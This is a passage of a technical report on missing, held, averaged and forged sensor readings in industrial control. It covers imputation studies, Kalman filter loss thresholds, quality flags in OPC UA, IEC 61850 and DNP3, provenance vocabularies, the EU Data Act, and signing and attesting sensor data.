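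Chasalow and colleagues also tested gaps that were not random. In one version, the program lost 20 per cent of the values on safe green squares, 40 per cent on orange ones and 60 per cent on dangerous red ones. Multiple imputation still did best. In another, half the values were missing in a foggy corner of the grid and none elsewhere. When the imputation model also learned from its own filled values, a program that treated "missing" as a separate state did at least as well as multiple imputation. Values went missing only in the fog, but the imputation tended to place the program outside it, where the model had more observations. Multiple imputation still worked well when the model learned only from complete observations.

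The advantage of multiple imputation therefore held for several kinds of non-random gap, but all were milder than the reactor's. Even on red squares, each value arrived 40 per cent of the time, so the program had examples of danger to learn from. A transmitter that always cuts out above 185 °C provides no such examples. Chasalow and colleagues call their results preliminary, and a small grid is much simpler than an industrial process.

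Tomasetto, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks*, used an LSTM, a type of sequence model, to keep a flow controller working without some of its sensors. In their main test of sensor failure, simulated fluid moved through a channel past a round obstacle. The controller used readings from three velocity sensors to inject or remove fluid at the front of the obstacle, which reduced the energy the flow lost. It had learned to imitate optimal solutions that the researchers had calculated in advance. The LSTM predicted missing readings from the previous 20 steps of sensor data and of the controller's internal variables, with an average error of 0.19 per cent on test data.

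The researchers then made each sensor fail at each step with a fixed probability of up to 50 per cent. In five randomly chosen scenarios, the controller reduced the energy loss almost as well as with complete data. It also did nearly as well in three scenarios where all the sensors stopped working for the last two of the five seconds and the LSTM ran on its own predictions.

If the three sensors fail independently, each at a rate of 50 per cent, all three readings are missing at only one step in eight, and the chance that a given sensor gives no reading for the next 20 steps is about one in a million. The two-second shutdown was a harder test. The failures did not depend on the flow in either test, so the readings were missing completely at random.

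The LSTM might handle some non-random failures because it was trained on complete simulations, which included values that a failing sensor would hide. A plant whose transmitter cuts out above 185 °C would need a good simulation to supply those values. But if something outside the training data disturbed the flow while the sensors were off, the predictions would not change in response. Tomasetto and colleagues leave noisy sensors and uncertainty estimates to future work, so the controller does not yet have a way to identify unreliable predictions.

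Filling gaps can also do harm. Liu and Ma (2025), in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*, trained a program to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction where each vehicle had a set chance of going undetected. Without imputation, the program's score fell only from 410 to 376 when half the vehicles were undetected, and it outperformed a signal with fixed timing until about 80 per cent were undetected. Wrong data was much worse than missing data. When the researchers replaced parts of the road data with random values and added noise to the rewards, the program performed worse than the fixed signal at a noise level of about 10 per cent.

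Liu and Ma tested how accurate imputation has to be by filling the gaps with values whose error rate they could set. Imputation helped most when much of the data was missing and nearly all the filled values were correct. In traffic control, it was generally useful only if the error rate was lower than the share of missing data. In language tasks, imputation could be less accurate and still help. With up to 40 per cent of the words missing, it helped even when as many as two-thirds of the filled words were random.

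The researchers also tried a more realistic method for traffic, which marked an empty stretch of road as occupied if enough vehicles were around it. With 60 per cent of vehicles missing, the score was 22 points lower than without imputation, with a standard error of 15 for the difference, so the method may have had no effect.

Liu and Ma suggest two reasons why traffic control is so sensitive. Errors can build up over a series of decisions, and the software had no record of which values were missing, because an undetected vehicle looks the same as an empty road. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, so imputation might work better where missing values are marked. Vehicles also went undetected at random in the experiment. On a real street, a lorry may hide the cars behind it, so more of the missing vehicles would be in the queues that the lights are supposed to clear.

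### Missing quantities that don't affect the decision

In another test, Liu and Ma hid the far end of each 400-metre lane from the program. Although these gaps weren't random, the score fell sharply only when more than 70 per cent of the lane was hidden, probably because vehicles far from the junction barely affect which light should be green now.

Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, calls missing data "relatively ignorable" if, informally, leaving it out doesn't change the estimated best action. This differs from Rubin's question of why data are missing, because a reading can be missing for the worst possible reason and still not affect the decision. Bleile argues that Q-learning still converges on the best policy if the missing quantities are relatively ignorable, even though the usual proofs require the program to observe the full state.

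The paper illustrates this with a 2-by-2 grid on which a program observes its position but not a hidden setting. Reaching the goal adds 10 points, a trap subtracts 5 and each step subtracts 0.1. When the setting had no effect, the program averaged 9.79 points after 1,000 rounds of training. When one of the two settings reversed the direction of every move, it averaged 7.06. The example is too small to show how often real systems meet the condition, and Bleile says that checking whether a system meets it takes knowledge of the field or a test.

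Bleile's formal definition also differs from the informal one. It requires an estimate to have the same expected value with and without the missing quantity, which doesn't guarantee the same best action. Suppose the reactor's raw material is equally likely to be pure or impure. Continuing loses nothing if the material is pure and 0.08 of a batch if it is impure, while reducing the feed always loses 0.05. The expected loss from continuing is 0.04 whether or not the controller will be given the purity, so the formal condition holds for this estimate. But a controller without the purity value should continue, while one given a value showing impure material should reduce the feed. Someone approving a system should therefore use the informal definition and check whether any plausible value of the missing quantity would change the action.

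The age limit on held values is based on how far a quantity could have changed since its last reading, and the same reasoning often shows whether a missing reading needs to be estimated. If the reactor's last reading was 150 °C, taken 20 seconds ago, and the temperature can rise by at most 10 °C in that time, it is now at most 160 °C, apart from the thermometer's error. If the controller would continue at every temperature up to that limit, the software doesn't need to estimate the missing reading yet.

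### How many readings a Kalman filter needs

When a reading is missing, a Kalman filter can make its prediction and skip the correction, so its uncertainty grows until the next reading arrives. The uncertainty levels off in a stable process, but in an unstable one, where any deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step, each lost reading multiplies the error variance by *a*², and new disturbances add to it.

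Sinopoli and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, proved that such a filter needs a minimum share of the readings to arrive. Below that share, the expected variance of its error grows without limit. For a single unstable quantity, the share *p* must satisfy

*p* > 1 − 1/*a*².

Longer gaps are less likely but more harmful. The chance of losing *n* readings in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and such a gap multiplies the variance by *a*²ⁿ. The product of the two shrinks as the gap gets longer only if (1 − *p*) × *a*² is less than 1, which gives the formula.

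If deviations grow by a quarter at each step, *a* is 1.25 and more than 36 per cent of the readings must arrive. If deviations double at each step, more than 75 per cent must arrive. Measuring less often also raises the required share. In the first example, taking half as many readings increases the growth factor between readings from 1.25 to 1.56, so more than 59 per cent must arrive.

Better imputation can't lower this threshold. Mo and Sinopoli (2011) point out in *Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that the Kalman filter is still the optimal estimator in this setting, so no other way of filling the gaps from the same data would have a smaller expected squared error. Just above the 36 per cent threshold, the expected variance is finite but may still be far too large for safe control.

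*Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the threshold for the average absolute error differs from the one for the average squared error. For the absolute error, the argument about long gaps gives 1 − 1/*a*, or 20 per cent in the first example. Between 20 and 36 per cent, the average absolute error stays finite, but rare, enormous errors make the average squared error unbounded. Dey and Schenato, in *Heavy-tails in Kalman filtering with packet losses*, found that the errors of an unstable process with lost readings have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal one. A margin of three standard deviations may therefore give less protection than a designer expects.

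The formula also assumes that each reading is lost independently of the others. Real links often fail in bursts, a case that *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) analyses. If an outage has a fixed chance *s* of lasting another step, then by the same reasoning *s* × *a*² must be less than 1. At *a* = 1.25, *s* must be below 64 per cent, so outages must average less than about 2.8 steps. A link whose outages average five steps fails this test even if it delivers 95 per cent of its readings, far above the 36 per cent threshold for independent losses.

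The formula also does not cover losses that depend on the state of the process. The overheating transmitter might deliver 95 per cent of its readings over a month but none during a runaway. An engineer should therefore measure the arrival rate and outage length separately during upsets, or during tests that imitate them.

### When to impute and when to report a gap

Imputation is most useful for stored records, where later readings are available and someone can check the result. Live imputation is reasonable when other working sensors largely determine the missing value, the cause of the gap is known to be unrelated to that value, and the controller can reverse the action. If a loose connector disables one of the reactor's three thermometers, the controller can use the other two without imputation. A model that needs a complete set of inputs can receive an estimate based on those two, as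 long as no later vote counts the estimate as a third measurement.

The software should report a gap when the event being monitored could have stopped the sensor from reporting, or when the gap has lasted longer than any gap engineers have tested the imputation method on. It should also report a gap when an imputed value would be the only reason to take an irreversible action or to continue operating close to a dangerous limit.

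A system can also do both, giving the controller the imputed value along with its standard uncertainty, a flag showing that it was not measured, and the time since the last real reading. Chasalow and colleagues suggest a similar combination for future work. It would let a model use the estimate when gaps are harmless and still learn that some gaps signal a problem. The model has to train with the kind of gaps and the live imputation method it will encounter in operation, because training on records filled by interpolation would make it rely too much on the estimates.

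Some rules should apply regardless of what the model has learned. If the transmitter is known to cut out above 185 °C and stops transmitting after a reading of 184 °C, the controller should reduce the feed, whatever value the imputation method supplies.

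## Metadata that shows whether a value is original

The number 182.0 looks the same whether a thermometer measured it a moment ago, a gateway repeated it or a model estimated it. Only metadata, the information that accompanies a value, can distinguish these cases. Industrial standards already attach a quality code to most values. According to a comparison of these codes by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2013), their main purpose is to show whether a value is good. That doesn't establish whether the value is original, because a figure that a technician typed in can be good enough to use, and an original reading from a badly installed thermometer can be useless.

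### What a record should contain

To show that a value is original under the working definition, a record has to identify the device, give the time of measurement and list every processing step since then. If the list contains only reversible conversions, the value is original. An empty list should be recorded explicitly, because a missing list could mean either that there were no later steps or that nobody recorded them.

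A full record has eight parts:

- Device identity: the serial numbers of the sensing element and the transmitter, with the transmitter's settings. A name such as "reactor temperature 1" refers only to a position, and the thermometer there may have changed last week.
- Quantity and unit: 187 °C is close to the reactor's limit, but 187 °F is only 86 °C.
- Time of measurement and time of arrival: while software holds a value, the first stands still and the second keeps advancing.
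- Calibration state: the date, the result and the reference instrument, so that a reader can spot shared errors.
- Standard uncertainty of the value as it now stands: a held value is less certain than the reading it repeats, so copying the thermometer's 1.0 °C would be wrong.
- Quality flag: a summary that a program can check quickly.
- Processing steps, each with its software version and settings: a 5-second filter and a 20-second filter may have the same name.
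- A pointer to the unaltered readings, because nobody can recover them from an average.

### One record for a held and averaged reading

Suppose the reactor heats by 0.5 °C a second and thermometer 1 reports once a second. At 10:15:36 it reports 182.0 °C, and then its link fails. A gateway, which passes data from one network to another, repeats 182.0 °C for the next four seconds. At 10:15:40 the controller's software averages the last ten values, six live and four held:

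(179.5 + 180.0 + 180.5 + 181.0 + 181.5 + 182.0 + 4 × 182.0) / 10 = 181.25 °C.

The record for this average could look as follows. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 181.25 °C |
| Quantity | Temperature of the liquid, reactor 1, thermowell 1 |
| Device | Platinum thermometer PT-4471 with transmitter TX-0932 |
| Device settings | Matched curve, range 0–200 °C, damping 5 s |
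| Period covered | 10:15:31 to 10:15:40 |
| Last live reading | 182.0 °C at 10:15:36 |
| Arrival at the controller | 10:15:40.2 |
| Calibration | 12 March 2026, reference thermometer REF-08, passed |
| Standard uncertainty | 1.0 °C for each live reading, not yet calculated for the average |
| Quality flag | Uncertain: 4 of 10 values held |
| Step 1 | Gateway 2, hold function 3.1: repeated the last reading four times after losing the link |
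| Step 2 | Controller, averaging function 1.4: mean of ten values, equal weights |
| Unaltered readings | Archive series R1-T1-device, 10:15:31 to 10:15:36, nothing received afterwards |

The average alone suggests that the reactor is almost 9 °C below its limit. A program that reads the record can see that the last live reading is four seconds old. With 5 seconds of damping, the reactor can tolerate a hold of only 3 seconds at 182 °C, so the controller should already have switched to another thermometer or reduced the feed.

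The liquid is at 186.5 °C, 5.25 °C above the average. Damping in the transmitter accounts for 2.5 °C of the difference, averaging for 2.25 °C and the hold for 0.5 °C. A quality code would normally mark only the hold, the smallest of the three, so the record needs the processing steps and device settings as well as a flag.

### Quality codes in OPC UA

OPC UA, the standard for exchanging industrial data, sends a status code with each value. OPC Foundation's *7.38.1 General* defines it as a 32-bit number whose first two bits give the class. A receiver may use a good value, should take care with an uncertain one and must never use a bad one. Further bits give the reason. OPC Foundation puts these four in the uncertain class:

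- Substitute value: someone has overwritten the value by hand.
- Last usable value: whatever was updating the value has stopped doing so, for example because an engineer removed the connection between two variables. A lost link has a separate code.
- Simulated value.
- Sub-normal: the value comes from several sources, and too few of them are good. An average of the reactor's three thermometers could carry this code after one had failed.

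A forced value typically carries the code "local override", which belongs to the good class. It is hard to tell apart from a "substitute value", which is classed as uncertain. If a technician types in 180.0 °C, a program that accepts only good values will keep or reject it depending on which code the server's programmer chose. The classification is deliberate, since IEC also requires a good class for local override in an older OPC standard, presumably because an operator who enters a value intends the system to use it. A receiver that needs original values has to read the whole code and treat local override as a substitution.

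Two more bits show whether the value is at a limit. A thermometer at the top of its range can report 200 °C marked "high", so the receiver should read it as "at least 200 °C". A server that doesn't support these bits must set them to zero, but zero also means that the value is free to change.

When a program reads from an archive, another group of bits distinguishes raw, calculated and interpolated values. The three are mutually exclusive, and OPC Foundation's *5.3.3.1 General* explains that they show whether the archive stored the value or worked it out for the request. A held 182.0 °C that reached the archive is therefore "raw". The code for raw is also two zeros, the same as if nobody had set the bits. An older standard for historical data, listed in MathWorks' *OPC HDA Quality Values*, avoids this ambiguity by giving raw its own bit, so a program can tell when a value hasn't been marked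 raw.

OPC UA also sends two timestamps. The source sets one when the value changes, and every later server must pass it on unchanged. Each server adds its own to show when it last knew the value was accurate. OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* gives the example of a device that checks a value every half second and last reported a change three minutes ago. The source timestamp is three minutes old, but the server's recent timestamp shows that the value is still current. The receiver should therefore judge the value's age by the server's timestamp while the link works, and by its own clock once the link has failed.

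### Substituted and forced values in IEC 61850 and DNP3

Electrical substations use the IEC 61850 standard, which records a value's origin separately from its validity. The source is either "process" or "substituted" (IEC, 2020), and separate marks identify test values, old data and values that an operator has frozen. According to *IEC61850-7-5 #6768*, an entry on the UCAIug users' group's issue list, switching on substitution disconnects the real process and changes the source to "substituted". A value can therefore be both valid and substituted, which avoids the choice between OPC UA's two codes.

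But a value marked "process" may not be original, because IEC's comparison defines the mark as covering both values from input hardware and values that an application calculated. "Process" is also the default, and a device that doesn't support the mark may leave it out of the message. TASE.2, a protocol that control centres use to exchange data, is more precise because it separates values that came from a remote site from those that were calculated, entered by hand or estimated.

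DNP3, a protocol that utilities use to collect data from remote sites, needs only one byte of flags for each analogue value. Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 mapping configuration page* lists the bits, two of which mark forced values. According to Schneider Electric's *DNP3 Driver-Specific &lt;Update Type&gt; Status Values*, "local forced" means an override at the outstation, the unit that sends the data, and "remote forced" means an override on a device beyond it. A maintenance crew therefore knows where to look for the override. Another bit marks a restart, after which the value may be the last known one, a default such as zero or a random number left in memory.

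| Situation | OPC UA | IEC 61850 | DNP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone forces a value | Good (local override) or uncertain (substitute value) | Source is "substituted" | Local or remote forced |
| The link fails and the old value remains | Uncertain, no communication | Old data | Communication lost |
| The value is simulated or a test | Uncertain, simulated | Test | No flag |
| Software calculated the value | Marked only in archive data | "Process", as for a measurement | No flag |
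| All bits are zero | Good | Valid, from the process | Not online, so suspect |

The last row matters most for a system that has to detect altered values. A healthy DNP3 value has its "online" bit set, and Schneider Electric advises treating data without it as stale or suspect. If software fails to set the flags, a DNP3 value therefore looks suspect, whereas a value in the other two standards looks healthy. DNP3's flags can still miss a failure, because "communication lost" describes the link beyond the outstation. If the link between the outstation and the controller fails, the controller receives no new flag, and the last one it received may still be "online".

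BACnet, a protocol for building equipment such as cooling plants, also has an "overridden" flag, one of the four status flags listed in the OPC Foundation's *7.20.3.1 Variable Status_Flags*. None of these codes can indicate that a filter has smoothed a reading or by how much, and none includes the reading's standard uncertainty.

### PROV and SOSA/SSN

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes two vocabularies that can describe the missing steps. PROV, a Recommendation since 2013, has three basic types: entities, such as values; activities, which use or produce entities; and agents, such as people or programs, which are responsible for activities. The Semantic Sensor Network ontology (SSN), a Recommendation since 2017, describes the measurement itself. Its core, SOSA, links each observation to a sensor, a procedure, the observed property and the thing that has that property. W3C's *Semantic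 Sensor Network Ontology* (2025) is the first public draft of a new edition.

Both vocabularies use short statements that link two things. Some of the statements for the reactor's average would be:

| First item | Link | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Observation at 10:15:36 | made by sensor (SOSA) | Thermometer PT-4471 |
| Observation at 10:15:36 | has feature of interest (SOSA) | Liquid in reactor 1 |
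| Observation at 10:15:36 | phenomenon time (SOSA) | 10:15:36 |
| Held value at 10:15:40 | was derived from (PROV) | Result of the observation at 10:15:36 |
| Average, 181.25 °C | was derived from (PROV) | Held value at 10:15:40 |
| Average, 181.25 °C | was generated by (PROV) | Averaging run at 10:15:40 |
| Averaging run at 10:15:40 | was associated with (PROV) | Averaging function 1.4 |

A program can follow the "was derived from" links from the average back to the thermometer. SOSA also distinguishes phenomenon time, when the result applies to the liquid, from result time, when the observation was completed. If a laboratory takes a sample at 10:00 and finishes the analysis at 10:40, the phenomenon time is 10:00 and the result time is 10:40.

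The vocabularies provide terms but don't ensure that anyone uses them fully. If the gateway's software recorded nothing, the average would appear to come from ten observations. In data of this form, a missing statement normally means "unknown", so a value with no recorded derivation isn't necessarily original. To rule out unrecorded steps, the publisher has to declare that the list of steps is complete.

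### Raw and inferred data under the EU Data Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Data Act* (2023) gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. A plant that uses a networked pump could rely on the Act to get the pump's readings from its maker. The Act covers raw data, which the product generates without further processing, and pre-processed data, which has been made understandable and usable. On a strict reading, even a temperature that a transmitter calculated from a resistance is pre-processed.

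The Act does not cover information inferred or derived from the data through additional investment. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Parliament's draft put this distinction in Article 3, but the final text has it in recital 15, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation and imposes no duties of its own. The recital's examples include data that complex proprietary algorithms infer from several sensors, so a soft sensor's estimate may be outside the Act, while a simple one-minute average is probably inside it. Lindholm, in *drawing the line between data and information*, warns that the boundary leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

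Recital 15, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, requires the relevant metadata, including basic context and a timestamp. It doesn't mention calibration, uncertainty or processing steps. A seller could plausibly argue that a filtered temperature with a unit and a time satisfies it, so a buyer who needs to identify original values should ask for the missing fields in the contract. The wording may also change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke (2025) published a version of the Act that reflects them.

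### How flags get lost

Some values never receive a meaningful flag. OPC UA requires a server that doesn't support status information to send "good". On some controllers, a program can set the status itself. Beckhoff documents a variable for this on its controllers, in which 0 means good. A variable that nobody sets usually contains 0, so if a programmer builds a hold function and forgets to set the status, the controller will send held values as good. Someone could also make a device send a false code deliberately, and only an authenticity check would reveal that.

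Other flags disappear in translation between protocols. IEC warns that a loss of quality information is likely because standards neither support the same codes nor define them identically. Three sets of rules disagree about the reactor's held reading:

- OPC UA's own code list translates "bad, last known value" from a field device into an uncertain code, with the old reading attached.
- OPC Foundation's *A.3.2.3 Quality*, which covers data from the older OPC Data Access standard, translates the same code into "bad, out of service". It also discards any quality information that the vendor added.
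- OPC Foundation's *6.8.1.3 Classic Status*, which covers older field devices, gives "bad, communication error".

OPC UA requires the value to be empty when the code is bad, so the controller receives 182.0 °C under the first set of rules and no value under the other two. A code can also keep its name but change its meaning between standards. According to MathWorks, "last usable value" marks stale data in the older standard. OPC UA explicitly rules out that use, so the receiver has to detect stale data from the timestamps.

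In the opposite direction, OPC Foundation's *A.4.3.3 Quality* has no entry for substitute or simulated values, so a simulated temperature might reach an older program with a general or wrong code. Updating the older software isn't always enough. Lock's *status_codes.rs* lists the codes that an open-source OPC UA library recognises, and it also omits simulated values. A program that uses the list can still determine from the first two bits that the value is uncertain, but not why.

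Marks can also be lost when a function calculates a new value. A working group's notes from October 2023 (Haecker, *Propagation of detailQual*) recommend that IEC 61850 functions typically don't pass on an input's source or the detailed reasons for its quality. A result based on a substituted voltage can then carry the source "process". Another committee had asked for an exception for phasors, which describe the size and timing of an alternating current, because their users need to know the quality of the samples behind them. More marks may be lost between the substation and the control centre. IEC notes that many implementations of a common protocol for this link don't support every quality mark, and it treats only "overflow" and "invalid" as mandatory for measured values.

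An average of good and doubtful data gets a single status code. Under OPC Foundation's *5.4.3.2 StatusCode calculation*, the code of a time-weighted average depends on the share of each kind of data. In the reactor's ten seconds, 60 per cent of the data is good and 40 per cent is uncertain. The default settings in OPC Foundation's *4.2.1 General* count uncertain data as bad, and an average is coded good only if all the data is good, so this one is coded uncertain. If one setting is changed to count uncertain data as good, the average is coded good. A note beside the defaults suggests that uncertain values should still count as uncertain in the result's code, so two servers may handle the same data differently.

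The average can change too. In a reply in the forum discussion *OPC UA Aggregates-Treat Uncertain As Bad* (Appireddygari, 2016), Paul Hunkar explained that OPC UA's plain average uses only good values, while its time-weighted average leaves out only bad ones. The plain average of the six live readings is 180.75 °C, which is half a degree lower than the average with the held values and a full degree lower than ten live readings would have given. Leaving out the held values made the error larger because the temperature was rising. An average of ten forced readings, which carry the code "local override", is marked good under either setting, so its status doesn't show that the readings were forced.

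Storage and retrieval can remove whatever flags remain. Cognite's *Status codes*, the documentation of an industrial data platform, sets out four defaults:

1. If a value has no code, the platform treats it as good.
2. A query returns only good values.
3. It returns no codes unless the user asks for them.
4. Averages, minimums and maximums leave out uncertain and bad values.

In the earlier example, a technician forces the temperature to 180.0 °C for an hour. If the server uses "local override", a default query returns an hour of steady 180.0 °C with no mark to show that anyone intervened. If the server uses "substitute value", the query returns nothing for that hour. The gap is also unmarked, and software that prepares training data may fill it with a straight line between the readings on either side.

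The defaults can also remove the most dangerous readings. OPC UA classes a reading at the end of the sensor's range as uncertain. If the liquid reaches 230 °C and the thermometer reports its maximum of 200 °C with a "high" mark, a default query leaves that reading out. The data is then missing not at random, as with the overheating transmitter. Cognite lets users request the omitted values and their codes, and anyone who exports training data from such a platform should request them.

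Many models at the end of the chain take a plain table with one number per sensor, so any flag that gets that far is lost there. An engineer can find where a flag is lost by forcing one input during maintenance and checking its flag at every later stage.

### How much provenance to keep

Suppose a plant has 5,000 sensors that each report once a second, or 432 million readings a day. The full record for the reactor's average takes roughly 1,000 bytes as text. If every reading had a record that size, the plant would produce 432 gigabytes a day and need 40 megabits a second of network capacity. With only an 8-byte number, an 8-byte timestamp and a 4-byte status code, each reading would take 20 bytes, and the plant would produce less than 9 gigabytes a day.

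Most of the full record rarely changes. The plant can list the device, its settings, its calibration and the usual processing steps once, in a numbered entry. If each reading includes that number, which takes another 4 bytes, the total is about 10 gigabytes a day, and a reader can still reconstruct most of the record. When someone changes a setting, the software must create a new entry and keep the old one, because overwriting it would make every earlier reading with that number appear to have the new setting.

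Holds and overrides begin and end too quickly for such an entry, so each reading needs its own marks. One byte is enough, as in DNP3. A designer could assign its eight bits to "contains a live measurement", "held", "forced or default", "simulated or test", "estimated", "averaged or filtered", "at lower limit" and "at upper limit". A byte of zeros would mean the origin is unknown. When software combines several values, it should set every mark that any of them carried. The reactor's average would be marked as live, held and averaged.

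If every mark is passed on, results far down the chain would carry nearly all of them. If one thermometer drops out for a second each minute, every one-minute average is marked "held", and operators will learn to ignore the mark. An extra byte recording the share of altered data would distinguish an average with 2 per cent held values from one with 40 per cent. The extra byte is probably justified for a value that feeds an irreversible action, but not for one shown only on a canteen display.

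Camera metadata takes very little storage compared with the unaltered images. A colour camera recording uncompressed images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels at 30 frames a second produces about 187 megabytes a second, while a full text record with every frame adds 30 kilobytes a second. A car or robot could keep the last minute of original images in a temporary store, about 11 gigabytes per camera, and save them permanently only when a gate rejects something or the system takes an irreversible action. A thermometer's original readings take up so little space that there is little reason not to keep them all.

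A reasonable minimum for a live controller is therefore the value, the time of the last real measurement, the byte of marks and the number of the stored entry. That entry can include the uncertainty while the reading is live, but the software has to recalculate the uncertainty after it holds, averages or estimates a value.

### What the model should receive

A designer can give a learned controller the flag and the age as inputs, or write a rule that blocks some values before they reach it. With these inputs, the controller can learn that a temperature from two seconds ago is almost as useful as a new one and that one from thirty seconds ago isn't, but only if its training data contained such cases. If a default query removed every doubtful value from that data, the flag was constant during training, and the controller won't have learned to respond when it changes in operation.

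A blocking rule is easier to check, but it should depend on the reason for the code. In the reactor, a rule that accepts good values and blocks all others would block the 200 °C reading at the upper limit, which shows that the liquid is dangerously hot, and accept the technician's forced 180.0 °C.

For the reactor, a fixed rule should block simulated and test values whenever the controller's outputs can move real equipment. It should replace forced and default values with "no value". A held value can pass until it reaches its age limit. A reading at the upper limit should pass with its mark, and a separate rule should treat it as "at least 200 °C" and reduce the feed whatever the model recommends. An imputed value can pass with its standard uncertainty. If a value arrives without metadata, the rule can't check its age, so the value shouldn't be the only basis for continuing to run the reactor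 near the temperature limit.

The model should also receive the marks for each value that passes the blocking rule, and a mark for each value the rule blocked. Each mark should be a separate input of 0 or 1, with the value's age in seconds. The OPC UA code is unsuitable as a single numerical input because the differences between codes have no meaning that a model could use: "good" is 0, "local override" is 9,830,400 and "last usable value" is 1,083,179,008. The blocking rule should be in a separate program, so that retraining the model can't weaken it.

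## Checking that a value and its metadata are authentic

A rule that blocks simulated values works only if each value is marked correctly. Anyone who can change a temperature on the network can usually change its timestamp and quality flag too, so the metadata needs the same protection as the value. Checking authenticity means answering four separate questions, and answering one may leave the others unanswered.

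| Question | Check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did this device send the value? | Digital signature made in the device, and attestation of its software | Someone may have copied the key |
| Is the value unchanged? | The same signature, or a signed record of each processing step | The device may have altered the value before signing it |
| Is the value fresh? | Counter, timestamp or challenge | The device may have signed an old measurement |
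| Is the value true of the world? | Comparison with physics or an independent sensor | All the readings may be wrong in a consistent way |

### Signatures, freshness and attestation

To sign a reading, the transmitter combines it with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device, and calculates a short code. The receiver can use a matching public key to check the code but not to produce one. If someone changes 187.0 °C to 182.0 °C on the way, the check fails. A message authentication code takes less computation and protects the link just as well, but both sides share one secret key. The receiver could therefore have produced the same code, so an investigator can't use it to prove that the reading came from the transmitter.

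The signature should cover the metadata too. If it covers only the number, someone can relabel a simulated reading as live, or pass off thermometer 1's reading as thermometer 2's. When the device signs also matters. The faulty unit on Qantas flight 72 probably mislabelled its values internally, so if it had signed them afterwards, the false angle-of-attack values would have carried valid signatures.

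*An Impact Aware Defense against Stuxnet*, a paper on securing industrial controllers, lists protection against replay as a separate requirement from proof of source and detection of changes. The separation is justified because a signed reading of 182.0 °C from yesterday still passes the signature check today. Usually, the device includes a counter in the signed data and increases it with every message, so the receiver can reject replayed messages. But the counter shows only the order of messages. If a congested gateway delivers every message 30 seconds late, the counter values still arrive in sequence, although every reading is out of date.

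A signed timestamp shows how long a message took to arrive if the transmitter's and controller's clocks are both right. A challenge works without a common clock. The controller sends a random number, and the transmitter includes it in its next signed message. If the reply arrives 0.2 seconds later, the transmitter must have signed it within that time. The measurement may still be older, because the transmitter could be repeating a stored value, so the signed data should also include the time of measurement.

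Someone who has replaced the transmitter's software may be able to sign false readings with the genuine key. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and vehicles, point out that authenticating a device doesn't establish its integrity. Remote attestation is meant to fill this gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes the general scheme in its Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) architecture. For the reactor's transmitter, it could work as follows:

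1. When the transmitter starts, a protected part of it calculates a fingerprint of the software and settings.
2. The protected part signs the fingerprint together with a fresh challenge. The result is the evidence.
3. A separate program, the verifier, compares the evidence with the fingerprints that the manufacturer or the plant has approved.
4. The controller receives the verifier's result and applies its own rule, for example to treat readings from an unapproved transmitter as "no value".

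Attestation that covers the settings could have revealed the offshore separator's 60-second damping. It can't reveal an error in approved software, and it misses a change made after start-up unless the device repeats the measurement. Feng and colleagues add that robots typically load their AI model's weights after start-up, so the weights need a separate check. The same applies to the learned model in a soft sensor.

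### A signed reading passes through a gateway

Suppose thermometer 1 signs ten readings while the liquid heats by 0.5 °C a second, from 177.5 °C in message 4,101 to 182.0 °C in message 4,110. A gateway then averages them to 179.75 °C, as its designers intended. None of the ten signatures covers this average. If the gateway attaches the last signature to it, the check fails just as it would after tampering, so a failed check doesn't show whether the value was forged or legitimately calculated.

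Even a reversible conversion invalidates the signature. If the gateway converts 182.0 °C to 359.6 °F, the receiver has to convert it back to exactly the original format before it can check the signature.

Giving the gateway a copy of the transmitter's private key would make the check pass, but nobody could then tell whether a value came from the thermometer or the gateway. There are three better options:

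- The gateway signs the average with its own key, together with the version of the averaging function and a fingerprint of the ten input messages. An auditor can check the calculation later from the archived readings. In the meantime the controller has to rely on the gateway, which therefore needs attestation too.
- The gateway sends the ten signed readings along with the average. The controller checks the signatures, uses the counters to confirm that no message is missing, and repeats the calculation.
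- The gateway forwards only the signed readings, and the controller averages them.

For a thermometer, forwarding the signed readings is the simplest choice. A 24-byte reading with a common 64-byte signature is 88 bytes, so ten take less than a kilobyte. Forwarding also lets the controller detect an undeclared hold, because each message the gateway repeats has the same counter value. With camera images, forwarding every original may take too much network capacity, so a signed record of the processing is more practical.

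In a longer chain of programs, each program can sign a description of its own step together with a hash of the record it received. The signatures show which program described each step, although the description may still be wrong.

The security built into industrial protocols often doesn't protect a reading along its whole path. OPC UA can sign every message between two programs, but the signature protects the message only on the link between them. If a gateway receives a reading over one secure link and sends it over another, the new message has a valid signature even if the gateway changed the reading.

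### Deceiving a sensor before it signs

Even if every key is safe, a signature can't show that the liquid is really at 182 °C. The argument has four steps:

1. The device calculates the signature from the number it has measured.
2. That number depends on the heat, light, sound or radio waves that reach the sensing element.
3. Something outside the device can change what reaches the element without affecting the software or the key.
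4. The device then signs a false number in the normal way, and the signature is valid.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how a signing sensor works, and step 4 follows from the other three, so the argument depends on step 3. Accidents are enough to establish step 3, because the sand in the thermowell and the water that froze inside the angle-of-attack sensors near Perpignan produced false readings that a transmitter would have signed without any error.

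Attackers can also deceive sensing systems, at least under test conditions. Feng and colleagues review attacks on most of the sensors that robots and vehicles use. Printed patterns and projected light can make camera software overlook an obstacle or mistake a red traffic light for a green one. Laser light can add false points to a LiDAR scan or hide real objects. Sound can disturb the tiny moving parts of an inertial sensor, and counterfeit satellite signals can shift a vehicle's calculated position. Feng and colleagues also note that an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure as an attacker's laser pulse. Designers therefore have to deal with false readings even where an attack is unlikely.

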